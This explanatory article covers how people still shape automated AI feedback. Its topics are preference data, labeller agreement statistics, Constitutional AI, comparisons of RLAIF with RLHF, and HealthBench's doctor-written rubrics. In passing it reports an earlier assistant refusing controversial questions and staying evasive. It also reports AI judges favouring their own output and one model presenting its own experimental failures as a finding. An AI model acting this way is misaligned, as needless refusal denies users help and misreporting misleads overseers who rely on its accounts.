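# Human judgement in automated AI feedback: spot checks, labeller bias and the reliability of preference data

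## Where people remain in an automated feedback pipeline

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a vast body of text. This teaches it to continue text, so developers add a second stage, called post-training, to make it answer questions well. In this stage, a person or an automated system has to judge which answers are good. At first, companies paid human labellers to read two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one, then trained models on these records, known as preference data. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

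AI judges, which are language models that label, compare or score a model's output, now do much of the judging that people once did. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimates in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and a machine comparison less than a cent. Training signals from an AI judge are called AI feedback, and reinforcement learning on them is called RLAIF. People still choose the requests, write the criteria, check a sample of the machine's labels and decide which numbers to trust.

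### One answer, step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. It includes "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as an example request. Later work has largely followed the paper's method.

Someone has to choose the prompts that go into the training set. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers who tried earlier models on an OpenAI web page, and capped each customer at 200. Labellers wrote the first batch, because customers then seldom phrased their requests as instructions. More than 96% of the material was in English. Using an AI judge changes none of these choices, and according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts are one of the main things for which developers still buy human work.

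The model then writes several answers to the career question. InstructGPT's labellers saw four to nine answers at a time, which makes 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. People choose which models supply the answers, and developers tend to use the model in training or a closely related one. The preferred answer is only better than the others shown, and all of them may be bad.

People can also supply the labels. About 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, and most of their work followed a screening test and written instructions. The researchers had to decide what labellers should prioritise when aims conflicted. Helpfulness to the user came first in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness came first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about", so an answer preferred in training could be marked down in the evaluation.

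When an AI judge takes over, a person still writes the instructions, now as principles, a rubric or an automatic test. In Constitutional AI, an early and influential case, the judge follows principles. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points. Lambert shows one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, in which giving exactly five distinct artefacts is a hard rule and using engaging language is a softer principle. For the career question, whoever writes the rubric would have to decide whether a sixth idea is a fault and whether encouragement can make up for vague advice. Some developers have a language model write a new rubric for every prompt, but a person still writes the instructions for writing rubrics, including the permitted weights.

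People must also check whether the AI's labels are accurate. Usually, people label a sample and their answers, called reference labels, are treated as correct. A spot check is any inspection of a small part of the data, and an audit is a spot check with a stated sample, a stated procedure and a record of results. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual testing, includes a careful audit. Two annotators sorted 100 questions into four categories, in shuffled order and on separate sheets, with the AI label hidden. The AI label matched an annotator's label 79.5% of the time on average, and 89.5% of the time on the 76 questions where the annotators agreed. Both figures are correct, and the person reporting the check chooses which to put first.

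Labels from every source go into training a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The remaining choice at this stage is which labels to keep. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) tried discarding hesitant labels and those from weak labellers in comparisons of summaries, but this generally made the reward model less accurate.

Nobody needs to look at anything during the training update. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. People set the strength of the penalty, and they can read samples along the way. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a training run that went wrong overnight while nobody was watching. A code change had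 flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so training pushed the model towards text that would get low ratings. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

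Somebody then has to judge whether the new model is better than the old one. Ouyang and colleagues used labellers' preferences as their main metric, on prompts from customers whose requests had not been used in training. They acknowledged that the labellers had not written these prompts and had to infer what the user wanted. At first they also asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful. That required too much speculation about how people would use the answer, so they switched to narrower questions, such as whether the text contained violence. An AI judge can produce all these scores faster, but when two of them conflict, a person still decides which one to base the release decision on.

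### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records only which answer won, while the reward model needs a number for each. The bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives answers A and B hidden scores, r_A and r_B, and sets the probability that a judge prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B))).

If one answer to the career question scores 2 and another scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73. Equal scores give 0.50, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, because the result depends only on the difference.

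The formula can also be used in reverse to turn votes into scores. If 73 of 100 labellers choose A, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(73/27), or about 1. Training fits scores to thousands of pairs at once by minimising the loss -ln P over the recorded choices, as Lambert derives it. For the pair above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so a label that contradicts the current scores changes them more than one that agrees.

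*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are consistent, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C; a single number captures everything that matters about an answer; only the difference between two scores affects the choice; and who the labeller is makes no difference. These assumptions often fail in practice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's choices can be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons, such as tone for one pair and accuracy for the next.

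The assumption that labellers share one underlying score matters most for the reliability of preference data. Of the 27 people who voted for B, some may have misread the answers and others may want a different sort of career advice, but the formula treats both groups as noise around the shared score. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers rate A two points above B, and the other 40 rate B four points above A. By the formula, each of the 60 picks A 88% of the time and each of the 40 picks it 2% of the time. A therefore wins 54% of all comparisons and receives the higher reward, although B's average rating is 0.4 points higher.

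*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) explains that when labellers' preferences differ, the fitted scores rank answers by comparisons won, even with unlimited data. This ranking need not match the ranking by average benefit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying the different groups of labellers takes rankings of three or more answers, so pairwise choices alone are not enough.

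### Error that cancels and error that stays

Random errors, such as skipping a line or clicking the wrong button, vary from judgement to judgement, so averaging many judgements tends to cancel them out. Averaging does not remove a labeller's bias, because bias shifts judgements in the same direction.

In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with one another on 72% of two-way choices between summaries. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%, as expected if part of the disagreement was random. If each labeller independently picks the better summary with probability 0.83, two of them agree in 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of cases, and a majority of three is right 92% of the time. But labellers who all lean towards the longer summary may agree just as often, and taking the majority of more labels would not remove that shared bias.

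Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about AI feedback, that human data are "high-noise, low-bias" and AI data are "low-noise, high-bias". If that is right, replacing human labellers with an AI judge reduces random error, which extra labels could also have reduced, but adds systematic error, which extra labels can't correct. The rule is loose, though, since Lambert's textbook also lists biases that models learn from human preference data, including a preference for length, flattery and strong openings.

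Measurement researchers draw a related distinction between reliability, how far repeated judgements of the same thing agree, and validity, how far a judgement measures what its designers want to measure. Labellers' judgements can be reliable without being valid. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human labels to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, and another 60,000 for news articles. Groups of three labellers then compared its summaries with ones people had written, and the majority preferred the model's for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the original, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on the news. Printing the first three sentences of the original also beat the human summaries, by 97% to 3% on Reddit and 89% to 11% on the news.

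The researchers wanted a model that could do more than copy, so for their purpose the labellers agreed with one another but were wrong. The labellers can be defended, because their instructions penalised inaccuracy but didn't cover copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers read 30 of the model's summaries from each source, they found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with at most 20 for versions trained partly on human summaries, which paraphrased more. On that view the fault lay in the instructions, and averaging the labellers' judgements could not have revealed it there either.

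A separate check of the Reddit task supports the same conclusion. When asked to pick the best of four summaries, two labellers agreed 46% of the time (±2 points), a labeller and a researcher 38% (±5), and two researchers 61%. The labellers seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two labellers who toss coins over a two-way choice will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement that labellers achieve beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

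kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement).

If each labeller picks the first summary as often as the second, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. The 72% agreement on the summaries then gives a kappa of (0.72 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.44.

The same calculation makes other tasks comparable. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, how often the student annotators agreed depended heavily on what they were judging. The kappas below assume even base rates, except the one for *INCLUDE-2.0*, which comes from the paper itself.

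| Task | Options | Raw agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better summary (Stiennon and colleagues) | 2 | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| More helpful answer (*RMB*) | 2 | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |
| More harmless answer (*RMB*) | 2 | 86% | 50% | 0.72 |
| Best Reddit summary (Ziegler and colleagues) | 4 | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Category of a question (*INCLUDE-2.0*) | 4 | 76% | about 26% | 0.68 |

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) repeats a 1977 convention that calls agreement values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The usual minimum for drawing research conclusions is about 0.67, and agreement on which answer is better falls well short of that here. Developers can tolerate this because a reward model pools thousands of comparisons, which reduces random error but not systematic bias.

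Kappa cannot show whether labellers are right, because a bias they share also raises it. A low kappa can mean that labellers were careless, that they were careful but wanted different things, or that they had no settled view and formed a preference while answering (psychologists call these constructed preferences).

Kappa also falls when nearly every item deserves the same label. Human experts in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappas were low because most of the items they checked were correct. If two people each call 95% of items correct, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so 92.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.22. Raw agreement can instead overstate reliability. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three AI judges with identical prompts often agreed in one category,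 mainly because the labels were so unbalanced. Their average kappa across all categories was 0.118.

### How much outsiders can see

Any of these checks requires the individual labels and a record of how they were produced. Lambert's textbook (November 29, 2026 edition) describes collecting preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process. No open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods behind it. The largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. It is not known how much of the preference data in the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI.

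Some of the reasons are commercial. A smaller contract with a data vendor runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000, and its standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the resulting data. Leading companies also regard human preference data as an advantage over their rivals. They normally keep their instructions to labellers private too. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them; Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* offers a recovered copy. Lambert also describes the path from written specification to data to the model's behaviour as largely unaudited. This is one practitioner's account, though Lambert has commissioned such data at the AI company Hugging Face. The agreement rates from Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues all come from OpenAI projects that are at least four years old, and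 outsiders cannot tell whether those rates hold for the people who label answers for the leading models of 2026.

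## Constitutional AI: AI labels guided by human-written principles

Constitutional AI is a training method that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2022. A language model follows written principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, a judgement people would otherwise make. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) called the list of principles a constitution and introduced the term RLAIF.

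Anthropic developed the method in response to a problem with human labels. Its previous assistant, trained on these labels, often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers for being harmless. Anthropic wanted an assistant that would decline a harmful request and explain why.

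### Critique, revision and comparison

Training starts from a model that has learned to be helpful through ordinary RLHF and will therefore help with harmful requests too. The researchers give it a request meant to provoke a bad answer. In one example, they ask for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. They then give the model a fixed instruction to identify ways its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. Finally, they tell it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the hack.

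Each such pair of instructions is one principle. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, and the software drew one at random for each of four rounds of revision. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the revised answers from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

When the researchers read samples, they found that many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. With large models, skipping the critique made almost no difference to the harmlessness scores. The researchers kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. The samples they read give reason to doubt this, since a mistaken critique could still lead to a good revision.

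In the next stage, the revised model writes two answers to each request. A separate feedback model, the AI judge, receives the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and one of 16 comparison principles, again drawn at random. Under one principle, the judge is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The label is a probability. If the judge gives option A a probability of 0.30 and option B 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, the label is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 in favour of A. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a gap of ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 between the reward model's scores for the two options. The model is trained to reproduce such gaps, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

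Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge write out its reasoning before it chose. This pushed its labels close to 0 or 1, and a label of 0.99 implies a gap of 4.6. Assistants trained on such labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers limited every label to between 0.40 and 0.60, which caps the gap at 0.41. They also tried a range of 0.20 to 0.80 but thought the narrower one worked better, so in effect people decided how much weight the judge's labels carried.

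### What people still supplied

The paper's abstract describes the principles as the only human oversight. That is true of the harmlessness labels used in training, but people contributed at nearly every other point.

| Part of the process | What people supplied | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Requests meant to provoke harm | Text written by crowdworkers | 42,496 of 182,831 |
| Principles | Wording and selection by the researchers | 16 for revision, 16 for comparison |
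| Example prompts | Sample critiques, revisions and comparisons to guide the model | A small set |
| Preference data | Comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296, mixed with 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness |
| Check of the judge | Pairs of answers written and ranked by the researchers | 438 |
| Final test | Crowdworkers' comparisons of finished models | 10,274 for helpfulness, 8,135 for harmlessness |

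Human comparisons made up 43% of the data used to train the reward model. A language model prompted with examples wrote 140,335 of the harmful requests.

Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" and thought that a wider group should redevelop them. They revised some principles after reading the output, which showed that assistants trained for too long became harsh or relied on stock phrases. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one assistant rejected the idea and then assured the user that they were valued and worthy. The reward model had encouraged this style, so its scores could not have exposed the problem. The revised principles were meant to discourage accusatory or overwrought answers, and the researchers judged informally that the behaviour improved.

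### A final test with new instructions

In the final test, crowdworkers held conversations in which two models answered each message, and they picked the better answer. Bai and colleagues converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The models trained on AI labels scored as more harmless than those trained on human harmlessness labels, with little loss of helpfulness.

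However, Anthropic changed its instructions to workers between collecting the human training labels and running the final test. For the training labels, it asked only which answer was more harmless, and an evasive answer could easily win. In the final test, it told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and open of two similarly harmless answers. The model trained on human labels was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it had learned, which Bai and colleagues say probably lowered its score. Anthropic had also switched from workers on Upwork and MTurk to workers from Surge AI.

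The researchers also trained a language model to predict crowdworkers' ratings of harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, and the results show how much the question mattered. By this measure, the model trained on human labels became less harmful as training went on, even though its harmlessness score in the pairwise test fell during the later stages. The experiment shows that AI labels based on a new standard beat human labels based on an old one, but new human labels collected under the new instructions might have done just as well.

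### AI labels scored against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) made a more closely matched comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained models from the same starting point on the same pairs of answers and changed only the source of the labels. The AI judge was the largest version of Google's PaLM 2. They showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order affected its choice, especially in smaller versions.

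The judge's score was how often it favoured the same answer as people did, measured on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task. With the best prompt for each task, it matched the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. If both options win equally often, those rates correspond to kappas of 0.56, 0.38 and 0.44.

Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with an estimate that people agree on 73% to 77% of the same summary data, and concluded that the judge did well. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because they kept only the summary pairs on which the human labeller felt highly confident, while the estimate for people covers the whole data set. People would presumably agree more often on the clear cases too.

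Human labels also helped to choose the judge's prompt. The researchers tried eleven prompts for the summaries, and the judge's agreement with people ranged from 69.8% to 78.0%. They used the prompt with the highest agreement to produce the training labels, so the AI feedback needed no new human comparisons but still depended on earlier ones.

People also judged the finished models. They ranked answers from several models without allowing ties, and the researchers converted the rankings into win rates.

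| Comparison by human raters | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

Neither figure in the last row differs significantly from 50%. Raters also judged separately whether each answer was harmless. They called 88% of answers harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the starting model. Both trained models gave longer answers, which raters may favour, but they still beat the starting model after a correction for length.

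The researchers also read the summaries and noticed differences that the even win rate did not show. Human feedback sometimes led to invented details, such as an age that the original post never gave. AI feedback sometimes led to run-on sentences, or to a closing question that the writer had not asked. The researchers then had people rank 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model had written which. They found no significant difference, though a sample of that size could easily have missed a modest one.

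### Validation by the judgement being replaced

Lee and colleagues used human preferences to choose the judge's prompt, score its labels and compare the finished models, so the argument for replacing human labellers still depends on their judgement.

This is reasonable if the aim is to produce answers people prefer, but weaker if the aim is accuracy or safety, because agreement cannot distinguish a judge that is right from one that shares the labellers' mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a labeller picks the better summary 83% of the time. A judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's would have to be right 92% of the time to agree with the labeller on 78% of pairs. A judge that is right only 83% of the time could reach the same agreement if both were wrong on 6% of pairs, rather than the 3% expected by chance. A shared bias could produce this overlap.

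Judging the AI by its agreement with human labels also penalises it for being more accurate than the labellers. If they miss a factual error and the AI judge catches it, its agreement score falls. The final comparison will not make up for this if the human raters miss the same error.

How often a judge agrees with people on individual labels is also a poor guide to how useful its labels are for training. The smallest version of PaLM 2 matched people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, a kappa of 0.25. Yet raters preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on the largest version's labels, and the difference was not significant. This is probably because many of the small judge's errors were random and cancelled out over thousands of pairs. Lee and colleagues warned that errors that do not cancel could pass from the judge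 into the trained model and grow. For medicine, law and employment, they recommended treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

### Did a better teacher explain the gains?

By 2024, developers of open models routinely used AI feedback. They usually trained a model to imitate answers from a stronger model, the teacher, and then trained it further on the preferences of an AI judge, the critic. Sharma, Keh and colleagues pointed out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024) that the teacher was often GPT-3.5 and the critic the much stronger GPT-4. The second step might therefore look effective only because the first had used poor answers from the weaker model.

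The tests used several open models and a fixed set of user requests. When models had first been trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, feedback from GPT-4 could raise their win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of 805 instructions, by more than ten percentage points. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better in every case. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers to imitate and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude, Anthropic's model, replaced GPT-4.

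A simulation with 100 possible answers suggests why. The teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback improved the student, but less than copying the teacher did, because the comparison pairs came from the student's own weak answers and contained hardly any good ones to reinforce.

No people took part in the AlpacaEval scoring. GPT-4, which had acted as critic, also graded the test, using the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that this favoured AI feedback, since the feedback-trained models had been trained on the grader's own preferences, and that the good results from imitation were therefore even more surprising. But the grading could also have favoured imitation, because a model that imitates GPT-4 will write like GPT-4 and will get higher marks if GPT-4 favours its own style. Human graders could have shown which effect was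 larger.

The Google results also limit how far the criticism applies. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was identical to the model at the start of training, so there was no stronger model to learn from. People still preferred the trained version's answers 66% of the time. Sharma and colleagues did not extend their claim to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare good answers than to write them. They also thought AI feedback could still be a cheap way to teach safe behaviour. Their work does not overturn Bai and colleagues' harmlessness result, but it undermines any estimate of the value of AI feedback that starts from a weak teacher.

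### Human input in 2026

All these experiments used models that are now several generations old. Lambert describes AI feedback as a default method in 2026 and says that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models. How much human work remains depends on the type of data. Stronger models now write most example answers for supervised training because at that scale they write better answers than most people, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. People are still needed for benchmarks and their correct answers.

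Academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones for preference data, yet the leading laboratories still pay for human comparisons. NVIDIA combined human preference data from the vendor Scale AI with AI feedback in its Nemotron models. Other researchers send difficult pairs to people and leave the rest to an AI judge. Lambert advises newcomers to begin with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human data eventually. One possible reason is that human data give finer control over a product's behaviour or a model's personality, but Lambert notes that nobody has studied this.

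People also write the standards that AI judges apply, either as a constitution or as a rubric, such as the criteria doctors wrote for the medical benchmark HealthBench. Much of the human influence that once came from individual labels now comes from these documents. A badly worded principle can affect every comparison in which the judge uses it, rather than just one, as a labeller's mistake does.

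### The case for AI feedback, and the judge's own biases

The most obvious argument for AI feedback is its low cost. At Lambert's 2026 prices, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost at least $183,000 from people and less than $1,830 from a model. The low cost also makes it practical to relabel a whole dataset when developers change what they want. Anthropic's human labels still favoured evasive answers after the company had changed its mind about evasiveness. With an AI judge, developers can edit the principle and generate new labels.

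Bai and colleagues also argued that written principles make the aims of training easier to inspect. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one, whereas tens of thousands of labels are too many to read and interpret as a whole. But the principles do not determine how the judge will apply them. The wisest answer can differ from the most polite one, and somebody has to read the judge's choices to see which it favours.

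An AI judge that applies the same principle every time is more consistent than a changing group of contractors, but its biases are consistent too. The best known is self-preference, a tendency to favour its own output. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answer may really be better. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* describes an experiment in which researchers labelled pairs of news summaries with either the correct sources or the sources swapped. Swapping the labels reversed GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's preference for their own summaries, so the judges were responding at least partly to the labels.

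Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Lambert is less concerned, arguing that developers seldom need a special judge model because companies already train their leading models extensively for judging. Both can be right, because a model may become more accurate overall and still favour its own answers in close cases.

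A judge's bias towards its own work does most damage when it compares that work with someone else's. In Constitutional AI, both answers in a pair came from the same assistant, so the judge could not favour one model over another, although it could still favour the answer closer to its own style. Comparisons between different models, or between a model and a person, lack this protection.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, and people grade the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a chart by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 that was cluttered with information, while an Epoch designer's version was clean and simple. In another task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra planned an experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as a finding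 about the models it was testing.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the successors of both models and four others on Epoch's work. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. If an AI judge that favours its own output labelled training pairs comparing such work with a person's, it could reward the faults that human graders mark down.

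## HealthBench: doctors' criteria applied by an AI judge

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer questions about health. It contains 5,000 conversations, and the model must answer the last message in each. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped build it, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. The doctors wrote criteria for the answers and gave each criterion a point value. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a later clinical test that borrowed the scoring formula, puts the total at 48,562 criteria.

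HealthBench's AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reads one answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. This is a narrower task than in Constitutional AI, where the judge chose the better of two answers under a broad principle.

### Scoring an answer by hand

Criteria carry between -10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. The score of an answer is

score = (points of all criteria met)/(sum of the positive points available).

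Suppose a user writes that they twisted an ankle yesterday and it is now swollen. The model replies: "It's only a sprain, so you don't need to see anyone. Rest it and keep it raised." An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to have the ankle examined if it can't bear weight | +8 | No | 0 |
| Advises rest and raising the ankle | +5 | Yes | +5 |
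| Asks whether the user can walk on it | +4 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | +3 |
| Rules out a serious injury without enough information | -6 | Yes | -6 |

The answer earns 2 of a possible 20 points, a score of 0.10. Without its first sentence it would score 8/20 = 0.40. The first sentence alone would score -3/20 = -0.15. Single answers can have negative scores because only the average over all conversations has a minimum of 0.

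Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of a UK government version of the test, groups the criteria by what they measure: 39% concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. It also lists a score of 0.13 for answers that physicians wrote without AI help. Physicians who could consult answers from OpenAI's models of April 2025 scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49. The low unaided score may mean that the physicians left out things that matter, or that the criteria favour a fuller answer than a doctor would normally write.

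### How OpenAI checked the judge

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' on 34 "consensus" criteria, which physicians had validated and which apply to many conversations. One is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed the physicians' labels from this comparison. The data contain 60,896 labels from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a label.

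The check covered only the consensus criteria, which make up 14% of the criteria in the full test, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). Physicians wrote the other 86% for individual conversations.

Physicians called the criterion met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would match 77% of their labels. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which scores the judge separately on "met" and "not met" and averages the two scores. The "not met" score is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's "not met" verdicts that physicians confirm and the share of physicians' "not met" labels that the judge matches. The "met" score is calculated the same way. A judge that always answered "met" would score 0.87 on "met" and 0 on "not met", or 0.44 overall. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, where 1 is perfect.

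On the same measure, physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation. OpenAI also ranked the judge among the physicians, and it came between the 51st and 88th percentiles in themes such as emergency referrals and handling uncertainty. OpenAI concluded that the judge agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* reports a similar result from an independent check on 411 oncology criteria, in which physicians scored 0.625 and a different judge, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.601.

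### What equal agreement permits

The reliability of OpenAI's conclusion depends on how well the physicians agree with each other. In HealthBench they agreed on 77.5% of cases. Chance alone would produce agreement on 65%, so kappa is about 0.36, slightly below the 0.44 for OpenAI's summary labellers.

Physicians agreed with each other on only 70% of cases about seeking missing information from the user. If every case has a right answer and physicians make independent mistakes, equally often in either direction, then each was right 82% of the time. A judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other would also be wrong on nearly one case in five. Under the same assumptions, if physicians agreed on just 52% of cases, each would be right 60% of the time, and a coin toss would agree with them 50% of the time.

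By the same arithmetic, a judge that was always right would agree with each physician 82% of the time in the 70% example. Borgohain and Mariathas are correct that contradictory labels limit the judge's score, but the limit is higher than the rate at which physicians agree with one another.

When physicians agree with each other, the judge matches their labels much more often. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians labelled 197 items based on HealthBench, agreeing with a kappa of 0.90, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4.1 matched the final label on 95.9% of items. The choice of reference label can also change the measured agreement. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

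Physicians agree with each other more often when they share a bias, such as a blind spot. Suppose they all overlook the same outdated advice in 10% of cases and agree on 75% of the rest, which makes their overall agreement 77.5%. An AI judge that had the same blind spot and was otherwise as good as a physician would agree with them just as often. A judge that caught the outdated advice but was otherwise no better would agree with them only 67.5% of the time, even though it would be right more often.

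Adding more AI judges does not solve this. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with two clinicians on 50 answers. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician, though the sample was small.

### Why physicians disagree

The calculations above assume that each case has a right answer, but physicians may also disagree because they hold different standards. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement but could not explain most of it. Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, so removing a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

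Missing information had the clearest effect on disagreement between physicians. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context. When the medical evidence was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Clearer conversations with more context might therefore reduce disagreement, though missing information explained only about 3% of its variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot distinguish settled differences of opinion from verdicts that a physician might change on a second reading.

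### When rubric scores become rewards

Developers can also use rubric scores as rewards in training, without inferring scores from comparisons. Training often needs far more criteria than doctors could write, so language models write many of them.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics outside medicine, on the safety of AI systems that use software tools. People revised the rubrics that GPT-5.1 had written for 200 tasks, correcting rules that were vague, too permissive or inconsistent with the task. The revised rubrics were generally stricter. On a scale from -1 to 1, scores from GPT-5.1's original rubrics differed from scores from the revised rubrics by 0.115 on average. For rubrics written by two other models, the average differences were 0.127 and 0.136.

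Although these gaps look unremarkable beside the 0.120 by which GPT-5.1's scores varied when it wrote the rubrics from scratch five times, the gap from the human revisions was mostly a bias towards leniency. The comparison also favours GPT-5.1, because the people started from its criteria and might have chosen others if they had written their own.

The judge's verdicts introduce further errors. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, had a judge assess each answer five times on every criterion. More than 40% of the training signals from HealthBench's criteria were unstable because the judge gave different verdicts on the same answer. Removing the randomness from the judge's output made it more consistent, but its agreement with experts was then more than 15% lower than when it reasoned at length.

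On PRBench, a set of finance and law tasks, the judge's verdicts matched experts' labels 72% of the time. Yin and colleagues then dropped criteria whose verdicts were too unstable to separate good answers from bad ones, and agreement rose to 96%. Filtering cannot explain the whole rise, because it dropped only 15% of the verdicts while wrong verdicts fell by 26 points, from 28% of the total to 2%. The experts' task had also changed, since they could now label a criterion as one to drop. A blind test on 100 HealthBench questions gives better evidence for the method. Experts preferred answers from the model trained with filtering on 72 questions and answers from the model trained without it on 9.

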